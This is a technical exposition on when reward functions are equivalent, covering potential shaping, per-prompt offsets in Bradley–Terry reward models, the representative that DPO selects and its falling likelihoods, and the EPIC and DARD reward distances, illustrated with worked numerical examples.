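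In Frye and Feige's example, a box blocks an agent's way to a goal in a small grid. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, but a longer route avoids this. Suppose there is no discounting and the learned reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives another reward function that fits the comparisons just as well.

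| Route | Steps | Learned reward | Learned reward minus 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Avoid the irreversible push | 7 | +1 | −6 |

Switching from the first reward function to the second changes the best route from the safe one to the unsafe one. The safe route takes two more steps and earns 1 more before the step penalty, so any penalty above 0.5 per step reverses the order. The example is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any task in which some routes end sooner than others.

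The two reward functions are in the same class when grouped by comparisons but in different classes when grouped by best policies, so the first grouping does not refine the second. If the process never ended, they would share a class under both rules, because a constant shift would then be a case of shaping. This episode ends at the goal, so the shift matters, as it did for the robot with an off switch.

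Developers can set the constant by fixing the average of the learned reward, but the value they pick affects the agent's behaviour. Frye and Feige point out that developers would have to tune this value again for each task, and that trying out values is a form of unsafe exploration. Comparing clips of different lengths would determine the constant, at least if people judge clips by their total reward. If one clip has three more steps than the other, adding a constant a to the reward at every step changes the difference between their totals by 3a. But people may not judge clips this way. Frye and Feige's own experiments used a simulated judge that scored a clip by how much better it was than what the judge's own policy would have achieved.

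Frye and Feige's solution is to do without a reward function. The agent's policy learns directly to predict which of two actions the judge prefers, so a constant per step never enters the calculation. The agent is short-sighted at first, and they counter this by showing gradually longer clips. They tested the method only in small grids, with a programmed judge that made no mistakes.

A constant of the opposite sign makes the agent linger. If we add 1 per step to the original reward, the safe route earns 8, while wandering for another ten steps before reaching the goal earns 18. A related problem in adversarial imitation learning is called survival bias. This method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. Let D be the classifier's probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1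 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. When D is 0.5, they are about 0.69 and −0.69. If an episode can end early and the reward is 0 afterwards, the first formula favours staying in the episode and the second favours ending it, even where the expert did the opposite. The two formulas differ by more than a constant, but the bias arises for the same reason, because the choice of formula determines how an ordinary step compares with the 0 that follows the end.

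### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Economists do much the same with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person's payoff from each action includes a random part that the person sees and the researcher doesn't. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that, under a standard assumption about the random part, the person's choices follow the same softmax rule as those of an agent with an entropy bonus.

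Both fields usually work with rewards r(s, a) that don't depend on the next state. S′-redistribution then changes nothing by itself, because there is only one reward to average. But it can still combine with shaping, by replacing the potential of the next state with its average:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

van der Laan and colleagues state that the rewards of this form are exactly those that produce the same softmax behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and possibly infinitely many states. For given transition probabilities, the behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes to cases that never occur.

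Researchers add a normalization to pick a single reward function from the class. A common one sets the reward of one reference action to 0 in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues trace it back to work by Rust in 1987. They say domain knowledge may justify it, for instance when the reference action is an outside option that plausibly has zero reward.

Let the robot's reference action be to stay where it is. Its true rewards for staying are 1 at the slow charger and 2 at the fast one. The potentials that turn both into 0 are 10 and 20, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 and 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0. The reward for crossing becomes 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. These normalized rewards reproduce the observed 57% exactly.

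Van der Laan and colleagues use another representative in their analysis, the logarithm of the observed policy. In this example, the reward is log 0.57 ≈ −0.55 for crossing, log 0.43 ≈ −0.86 for staying at the slow charger, and log 1 = 0 at the fast charger, where the robot has no choice. Every state has value 0 under this reward, because the exponentials of the rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1.

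Now suppose someone blocks the path. The robot can still try to cross, but every attempt leaves it at the slow charger. The two actions then have the same consequences, so the choice depends only on the difference between their immediate rewards.

| Reward function | Probability of crossing, path open | Probability of trying to cross, path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 57% | 27% |
| Staying set to 0 | 57% | over 99.9% |
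| Logarithm of the policy | 57% | 57% |

The normalized reward gives the wrong prediction because its 8 for crossing includes 0.9 × 20, the discounted potential of a charger that the robot no longer reaches. If we shaped the true reward again with the same potentials under the new dynamics, crossing would get 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the prediction would be correct. But the researcher has already stored the old average as a fixed number. In general, a change in the transition probabilities from P₁ to P₂ leaves an error of

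γ(E₁[Φ(S′)] − E₂[Φ(S′)])

in the reward for each action, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under the old and new probabilities. If this error is different for different actions, it can change the predicted choice. The logarithm of the policy goes wrong in another way: its state values are 0 under any dynamics, so it always predicts that behaviour will stay the same.

Some predictions don't depend on the normalization. In the original environment, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so van der Laan and colleagues can estimate differences in return between policies without knowing which reward is the true one. They can also estimate what happens when some actions become unavailable, because the remaining actions still lead where they did.

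Rewards that depend on the next state make transfer much harder. In the slippery floor example, replacing the rewards of −1 for arriving and +4 for slipping with −1000 and +4000 keeps the average at 0 when 80% of attempts succeed. When 81% succeed, the average is −810 + 760 = −50, so the robot should stay at the slow charger, although under the true reward it should cross. With larger numbers, an even smaller change in the success rate would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, a reward inferred from behaviour in the old environment is not guaranteed to have the right best policies in the new one. They prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor. These results describe the worst case over all reward functions that fit the data, so prior knowledge that the true reward is simple, or does not depend on the next state,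 can rule out many of those functions.

Observing behaviour in more than one environment also narrows down the possible rewards. If a researcher sees the robot try to cross 27% of the time when the path is blocked, the reward for staying must be exactly 1 higher than the reward for crossing. Among the shaped versions of the true reward, only those with equal potentials at both chargers fit this. These versions differ by a constant per step, which affects the robot's choices only if it can end the episode.

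## The per-prompt offset in Bradley–Terry reward models

We can add any number C(x), the per-prompt offset, to the rewards of all responses to prompt x without changing how well the reward function fits human comparisons. The comparisons therefore don't determine C(x), and the best policy doesn't depend on it.

Throughout this section, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 2 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference policy produces each response with probability 1/2, and the KL penalty has weight β = 1.

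### Why the offset cancels twice

With the offset, the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) / [exp(r(x, y₁) + C(x)) + exp(r(x, y₂) + C(x))].

Every term contains the factor exp(C(x)), so the factor cancels. In the example, people prefer the good response with probability σ(2 − 0), or 88%. If we add 100 to both rewards, the probability is σ(102 − 100), which is still 88%. The training loss depends on the rewards only through these probabilities, so the loss doesn't change either.

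Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function C(x) of the prompt x. Their Lemma 1 states that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, including when people rank several responses. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The factor exp(C(x)) cancels in the probability of each choice.

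Lemma 2 is about the best policy under the KL-regularized objective, which is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x)/β). It also multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, because Z(x) is the sum of these numerators over all responses. The two factors cancel, and the policy stays the same. In the example, it gives the good response with probability e²/(e² + 1), again 88%. (The two percentages agree only because β is 1 and the reference policy favours neither response.)

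The offset raises the value of the objective by C(x) for every policy. This doesn't affect how policies compare under one reward function, but it does affect comparisons between reward functions based on the values their best policies achieve.

### The offset as potential shaping

When a whole response counts as a single action, as it does for Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, the per-prompt offset is the same thing as potential shaping. To use the shaping formula, we add an end state after the response and set its potential to 0, as for any episode that ends. The shaping term is then

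γΦ(end) − Φ(x) = −Φ(x),

so C(x) = −Φ(x). A potential of 1 for the prompt in the example turns the rewards 2 and 0 into 1 and −1. Conversely, any offset is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −C(x).

The robot with an off switch could collect a constant shift more or less often, but here every response collects it exactly once.

We can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. Shaping then adds a term at every token, but the terms telescope. Without discounting, and with potential 0 for all finished responses, they add up to −Φ(x) again. If finished responses had different potentials, shaping could reverse the order of the responses, as with the two goals in Grześ's example.

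### What sets the offset in a trained network

The loss doesn't determine C(x), but a trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, so something else must determine it. The simplest case is a lookup table with a separate entry for each response. The loss depends only on the difference between two entries, so gradient descent raises the preferred one and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving their sum unchanged. When the difference reaches 2, entries that both started at 0 are at 1 and −1, and entries that both started at 5 are at 6 and 4. In a table, the starting values therefore determine the offset.

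Developers usually build a reward model from a fine-tuned language model by adding a linear layer that turns its final output into a single number. If this layer has a bias, a constant added to every output, the bias cancels in every comparison, so the loss leaves it at its starting value. The layer's weights change during training, and they affect the rewards for many prompts at once.

Suppose the network computes a feature for whether an answer contains working code. On programming prompts, people prefer answers whose code works, so the feature gets a weight of 2. The network then adds 2 to the rewards of both answers when both contain working code, and nothing when neither does. It assigns different offsets to different prompts, even though nobody compared answers across prompts, because it generalizes from differences within prompts.

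Such an offset may not be meaningful. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, points out that comparisons ground rewards only for items or features connected by similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, accordingly warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device. Learned offsets do carry some information, however, since *Poolwise* (2026) found that removing them made selections across prompts worse.

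### Ways to fix the zero

Statisticians faced a simpler version of the problem when they used the Bradley–Terry model to score a fixed list of items. Those scores have only one free constant, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes by requiring all scores to sum to zero. A reward model has a free constant for every prompt, so it needs one condition per prompt. The table applies several conventions to the example. For the second row, suppose that a human-written answer to the prompt has a reward of 1.5.

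| Convention | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 0 |
| Zero for the human-written answer | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean zero under the reference policy | 1 | −1 |
| Zero for the good response | 0 | −2 |
| Rewards of the compared pair sum to zero | 1 | −1 |
| β · log(π∗/π_ref), the form used in DPO | 0.57 | −1.43 |

The difference is 2 in every row.

OpenAI's researchers normalized the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by shifting its rewards so that human-written answers had a mean reward of zero. A single shift for all prompts fixes only an average. With two prompts, for example, the human-written answers could score 10 and −10 after the shift, and the offsets would still differ by 20, although nothing in the comparisons supports that difference. Subtracting the reward of the human-written answer to the same prompt fixes each offset separately,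 as in the table.

Mean-centring under the reference policy also works prompt by prompt, but developers have to estimate the mean by sampling responses. Setting one response's reward to zero needs no sampling, but any error in that reward shifts the rewards of all other responses to the prompt. If the reward model overrates the chosen response by 1, every other response's reward will be 1 too low.

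The pair-sum penalty fixes the offset during training instead. It adds

λ · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

to the loss for each comparison. Shifting both rewards changes only this term, which is smallest when they sum to zero. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses λ = 0.001, so the original rewards in the example would add 0.004 to the loss. The penalty also matters when developers combine several reward models, a use that a later section covers.

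With more than two responses per prompt, this penalty picks a representative but also slightly favors smaller differences between the rewards. Suppose people compare every pair among three responses with rewards 2, 0 and −2. The pair sums are 2, 0 and −2, and no offset can make them all zero. Shrinking the differences between the rewards would lower the penalty.

Results with the penalty are mixed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) added it to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and reports that it separated good from bad answers more clearly. Part of such an effect could come from aligning the zeros of different prompts, which makes scores pooled across prompts look better separated even if the ranking within each prompt doesn't improve. *BaseReward* (2025) tried weights from 0 to 0.1 in a reward model for images and text, and left the penalty out of its default setup.

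A convention that enters the training objective can also affect what a model learns. One example is value-incentivized preference optimization, which Chen and colleagues describe in their monograph. To encourage exploration, the method favours reward functions whose best policy achieves a high value. Without a fixed offset this would be meaningless, because raising C(x) raises the value without changing the predicted preferences. The method therefore subtracts the average reward of a calibration policy.

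In the example, the best policy achieves an objective of 1.43. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, we subtract 1 and get 0.43. If it always gives the good response, we subtract 2 and get −0.57. Neither result depends on the offset. But if the difference between the two rewards grows from 2 to 3, the first result rises to 0.86 and the second falls to −0.64. The choice of calibration policy determines whether the method favours a larger or a smaller difference. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration and describe a later version that uses the current policy instead.

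### The representative that DPO selects

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. To derive it, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the best policy for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it is an offset. Dropping it leaves another member of the same equivalence class,

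β · log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x).

In the example, Z(x) is (e² + 1)/2 ≈ 4.19 and its logarithm is 1.43, so the rewards become 0.57 and −1.43. We get the same numbers from the policy, as log(0.88/0.5) and log(0.12/0.5).

Theorem 1 of their paper states that every equivalence class contains a reward function of this form, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. An appendix adds that each class contains only one. The reason is that the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which means that

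Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies this sum by exp(C(x)/β), so the sum stays at 1 only if C(x) is 0. The rewards 0.57 and −1.43 give a sum of 0.5 × 1.76 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 1, while the mean-centred rewards 1 and −1 give about 1.54.

The theorem therefore selects one representative from each class, and this excludes no preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express. It also makes training practical. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences, in which Z(x) cancels. Developers can put the policy's own log-ratios into the loss and minimize

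−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Unlike mean-centring under the reference policy, DPO's choice of zero depends on β.

| β | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | −1.05 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −1.93 |

For a large β the result is close to mean-centring, and for a small β it is close to subtracting the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human-answer baseline used in earlier work as roughly a one-sample estimate of β · log Z(x). In the example, a response drawn from the reference policy gives an estimate of either 2 or 0. These average 1, whereas β · log Z(x) is 1.43, so on average this baseline is closer to mean-centring. Neither choice changes the best policy, but the baseline can affect training stability, as a later section explains.

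The sign of a reward means something different under each convention. With mean-centring, a positive reward means that a response is better than the reference policy's average. In DPO's form, it means that the best policy gives the response more often than the reference policy does. Suppose a third response has an original reward of 1.2 and is so rare that we can ignore its effect on Z(x). Its reward is 0.2 after mean-centring, so it is better than average, but −0.23 in DPO's form, so the best policy gives it about 21% less often than the reference policy does.

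### Falling likelihoods in DPO

DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the preferred response itself becomes less likely. If the example's two responses were the only ones possible, the probability of one would have to rise when the other's fell, but real prompts have countless possible responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the good and the bad response 1% each and spreads the other 98% over responses that nobody compared.

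| Policy | Good response | Bad response | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |
| A | 2% | 0.27% | 97.73% | 0.13 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.07% | 99.43% | 0.13 |

Policies A and B have the same loss because the good response is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the bad one under both. But under B, both responses have become less likely. Researchers call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement."

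A and B belong to different equivalence classes, so they don't contradict the uniqueness result. In DPO's form, the good response's reward is about 0.7 higher than the others' under A and about 0.7 lower under B, and no per-prompt offset turns one into the other. The data contain no comparison between the pair and the rest, so they don't determine which class is right. Comparing the good response with some of the others would help to decide.

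A drop in a response's probability is sometimes correct. The rare response with reward 1.2 would win 77% of comparisons with the bad response, but the best policy still makes both less likely because the good response is better. The policy gets worse, though, if the probability they lose doesn't go to something better. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning. Only a few responses to mathematics and reasoning prompts are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct answer is likely to end up on a wrong one.

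Recent experiments show how large the drop can be. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 comparisons. Between epochs 1 and 100, the average log-probability fell by about 33 for the preferred responses and about 76 for the rejected ones. By epoch 1000, the total drops were about 61 and 178, so the gap between the two averages had grown from about 12 to 129. This setting is extreme, with a small, old model and a thousand passes over 100 comparisons, but more than half of the preferred responses' drop came in the first 100 passes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) followed individual responses over four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

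The preferred responses' reward in DPO's form can fall during training and still end above zero, which means that these responses are still more likely than under the reference policy. In experiments with vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that this reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward ended at about −25.

### Why training lowers both, and proposed corrections

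Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain the fall by looking at gradients. Let s_w be the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the log-probability of the preferred response fastest, with its length showing how fast, and let s_l be the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along s_w − s_l. Up to a common positive factor, the log-probabilities then change by

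- preferred: ‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l
- rejected: s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖²

The researchers found that the two directions usually overlap, so s_w·s_l is positive. Pushing the rejected response down then lowers the preferred one too. For example, if s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then s_w·s_l = 1.6. The preferred response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.8. If the two gradients had the same length, the preferred response could not fall at first, however similar their directions were.

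Another explanation, given in several studies cited in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm*, is that the two responses in some pairs are very similar, which fits the gradient account. Other studies point to limited model capacity or to the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whatever was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model, where the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both decline.

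*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that a fall is inevitable. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. In the two-response example, the average is (0.57 − 1.43)/2 = −0.43. Responses must therefore fall on average, but preferred responses can still rise, as the good one does in the example. The argument is stronger when developers first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference policy, so they have little room to rise on average.

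The loss measures only the gain over the reference policy, so a successful update can also leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. If the reference policy gives the rejected response 95% of the time and the preferred one 5%, the best policy for our rewards still gives the preferred one only 28% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy favours the responses that people prefer. However, the derivation of DPO does not seem to need this condition. Its formula for the reward holds whichever response is more likely, and with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods would arrive at the same 28%. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that makes the preferred response more likely, but this changes the goal.

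Most proposed corrections for falling likelihoods treat the preferred and rejected responses differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues rescale the two parts of the gradient during training and report better benchmark results in several settings. They call this reward calibration, although it does not set C(x). In the numerical example above, giving the preferred response between 1.6 and 2.5 times the weight of the rejected one would keep it from falling while the rejected one still fell. DPO's equal weights are outside this range. ACPO, which is also asymmetric, kept the preferred reward near +10 in the vision-language experiments, with a slightly larger gap than DPO's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* proposes SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference policy when a preferred response loses probability. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the responses that fell in the first epoch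 kept falling.

Some newer objectives replace the shared difference with separate terms for the preferred and rejected responses. Lowering both log-probabilities equally then changes the loss, and policies A and B would no longer score the same. The comparisons still contain no information about responses that nobody compared, so the preference for A over B comes from the form of the objective.

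## Canonical forms and the EPIC distance

To measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one, researchers need a distance that ignores potential shaping and the scale of the rewards. Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It replaces each reward function with a canonical form that potential shaping can't change, then compares the canonical forms in a way that ignores their scale.

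### Comparing numbers and comparing policies

The most obvious distance between two reward functions, the average difference between their rewards for the same transition, can be large for equivalent rewards and small for very different ones. Multiplying the rewards of the robot with two chargers by 3 and adding 5 changed them by 7, 5 and 9 but left the best policy the same. Lowering only the reward at the fast charger from 2 to 1 gives a total difference of 1, but it changes the best policy. Crossing is now worth 9 and staying is worth 10, so the robot should stay.

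Researchers have usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. Training is slow, and a bad policy may be the fault of either the reward or the training. A good result can also mislead, because two rewards can share a best policy and still rank the alternatives differently, as with the robot that could also stand idle. If the best option later becomes unreachable, the agent may choose the worst remaining one.

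Gleave and colleagues built a similar case in a 3-by-3 grid. Two reward functions had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded. When the agent could slip, the best policy for one of them incurred a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The rollout method can't distinguish the two in the version of the grid where the agent never slips, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

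### The canonical form

EPIC needs a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the first, and let A be an action drawn from the second. The canonical form of a reward function R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

It is easier to read if we write m(s) for the average of R(s, A, S′), the reward for leaving state s with a random action towards a random state. The four terms are then

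- R(s, a, s′), the original reward
- +γm(s′), which cancels the potential of the next state
- −m(s), which cancels the potential of the current state
- −γ times the average of m over all states, which cancels what is left over and removes any constant shift.

To prove that shaping cancels, apply the formula to the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) alone. This is enough because the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms. Writing Φ̄ for the average potential, the four terms become

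- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′)
- −γΦ̄ + Φ(s)
- −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄

and they add up to 0. The proof uses the fact that S and S′ have the same distribution, so that both have the average potential Φ̄.

An example has two equally likely states, left and right, with potentials of 0 and 1, one action, and γ = 0.5. Under the pure shaping reward, the average reward m is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 for leaving the left state and (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75 for leaving the right one. These average −0.25, so the last term is +0.125.

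| Transition | Shaping reward | + γm(s′) | − m(s) | Last term | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Left to right | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Right to left | −1 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Right to right | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |

The canonical form differs from R only by shaping, so it belongs to the same equivalence class. It is the only shaped version of R whose average reward for leaving each state, over random actions and next states, is 0. EPIC therefore makes the average reward 0 for every state, just as mean-centring under a reference policy makes it 0 for every prompt.

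### Removing the unit

Multiplying a reward by 3 also multiplies its canonical form by 3. To remove the unit, EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line and doesn't change when we multiply one of them by a positive number. The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms over a third distribution, the coverage distribution, which covers whole transitions. The distance is 0 when the canonical forms rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. (For pure shaping the correlation is undefined, because a canonical form of 0 everywhere doesn't vary.)

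EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and can be 0 for two different reward functions, as it should be when they are equivalent. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query, for example because people have to provide it. Researchers can build a proxy once and compare every learned reward with it. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward within 0.1 of the proxy is within 0.15 of the true reward.

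### The choice of distributions

Equivalent rewards have distance 0 whichever state and action distributions we use, provided the distance is defined. For other rewards, the distance depends on these distributions. In the two-state example, suppose the true reward is 1 for moving from left to right and 0 otherwise. One candidate gives 1 for every arrival at the right state, including staying there. Another gives −1 for staying at the right state and 0 otherwise. We keep the coverage distribution uniform over the four transitions and change only the state distribution.

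| State distribution | Distance to "1 for every arrival" | Distance to "−1 for staying" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% left, 50% right | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10% left, 90% right | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The nearer candidate changes, even though the reward functions and the transitions used to compute the correlation stay the same. With only one action, an agent has nothing to decide, but the distances would be the same with several actions because these rewards depend only on the states.

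The state distribution determines which representative the canonical form is. With equal probabilities, the true reward's canonical form gives 0.375 for moving right, and with 90% of the probability on the right state it gives 0.055. Both canonical forms are shaped versions of the same reward, but correlation over single transitions depends on how the reward is spread over the steps.

Gleave and colleagues calculate how strongly one transition can influence this choice. If we raise the reward for going from x to x′ with action u by λ, the shaping that EPIC adds changes by at most

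λ(1 + γp(x)) · p(u) · p(x′),

where p is the probability under the chosen distributions. With 90% on the right state, an error of 1 in the reward for staying there can shift the added shaping by 1.305, while the same error for staying on the left can shift it by only 0.105. They recommend broad distributions, so that no single error has too much influence. In most of their experiments they took the state and action distributions from the same data as the coverage distribution, which leaves one choice instead of three.

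### The regret bound

A small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the wrong reward function. Let R_A be the true reward, R_B the learned one, and D their EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the regret of the best policy for R_B is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K depends on how well that distribution covers what the agents do. At every time step, neither reward's best policy may make any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution gives some transition probability 0 and one of the policies makes it, no K is large enough and the bound says nothing.

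The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, even an untested one, but it is often loose. In a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, a uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most 100² × 4 = 40,000. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. No policy can then lose more than 200, but with K = 40,000 the bound is 64 million times D, so it improves on this limit only if D is below about 0.000003. Leaving out impossible transitions makes K smaller. In practice, the theorem is mainly useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

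A large EPIC distance doesn't guarantee any regret. If every action leads to the same distribution over next states and earns the same average reward, all policies do equally well.

### Experiments against two baselines

Because no established distance existed, Gleave and colleagues designed two others to compare with EPIC. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to the returns of whole episodes. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state, which doesn't affect the correlation if all episodes start in the same state. If the starting states differ, a large enough potential can dominate the returns and push ERC close to 0 or 1.

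Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches the equivalence class of one reward function for the member numerically closest to the other reward function, then divides the distance between them by the distance an all-zero reward would have. NPEC needs no canonical form, but outside small examples it needs gradient descent to find the closest member. The result can also depend on which reward function comes first.

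The researchers first compared hand-written rewards for an agent that accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward was 1 near the origin and 0 elsewhere, and another was a shaped version of it. EPIC estimated the distance between equivalent rewards at less than 0.001, while for one such pair NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56. EPIC took just under two hours for 25 comparisons, and NPEC took more than eight. A rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds and still had narrower error margins than NPEC. Training policies instead would have taken about four hours.

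Next, the researchers learned rewards for a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. They trained one reward model by regression on numerical labels, one on preference comparisons, and two with AIRL, an adversarial method that infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. They also wrote a deceptive reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The coverage data came from a random policy, an expert, or a mixture of the two. To check the distances, they trained nine policies on each reward and measured their true return in this maze and in a test maze with the wall in another place.

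| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
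| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even for the unseen maze. But there are only four learned rewards, and the distances don't predict the finer ranking. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference model did better than policies trained on the true reward. A reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, which is another reason a policy's return is an imperfect measure of the reward it was trained on.

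The four learned rewards kept the same order by EPIC distance under all three kinds of coverage data, and each distance varied by less than a factor of two. NPEC was much less stable. With random data, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL reward as for the preference model, but with expert data it was only twice as large. The corresponding EPIC ratios were about 8 and 5.

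Mirage exposes a weakness of all these methods. Neither the random policy nor the expert goes near the distant spot often enough, so Mirage looks almost perfect on their data. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, produces data that reveal the problem. Narrow data can also reverse the ranking of ordinary rewards. When the researchers confined a random policy to a small square without the goal, the EPIC distance was 0.705 for regression and 0.463 for the preference model.

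### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC averages over random next states, so it evaluates the reward function on transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model's training data contains no such transition, so its output there may be arbitrary. In the two-state example, suppose the agent can never go from right to left, and a model that is otherwise correct assigns this step a reward of 100 instead of 0. The average m for leaving the right state rises by 50. Apart from a common constant, the canonical reward rises by 25 for moving from left to right and falls by 25 for staying on the right. The error on the impossible step therefore affects how EPIC compares rewards for steps the agent can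 take.

Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose next states. S′ now follows s and S″ follows s′, each after a random action, and the new form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Shaping cancels here too. The last term can still contain an impossible step from S′ to S″, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but both S′ and S″ are close to the agent's current state.

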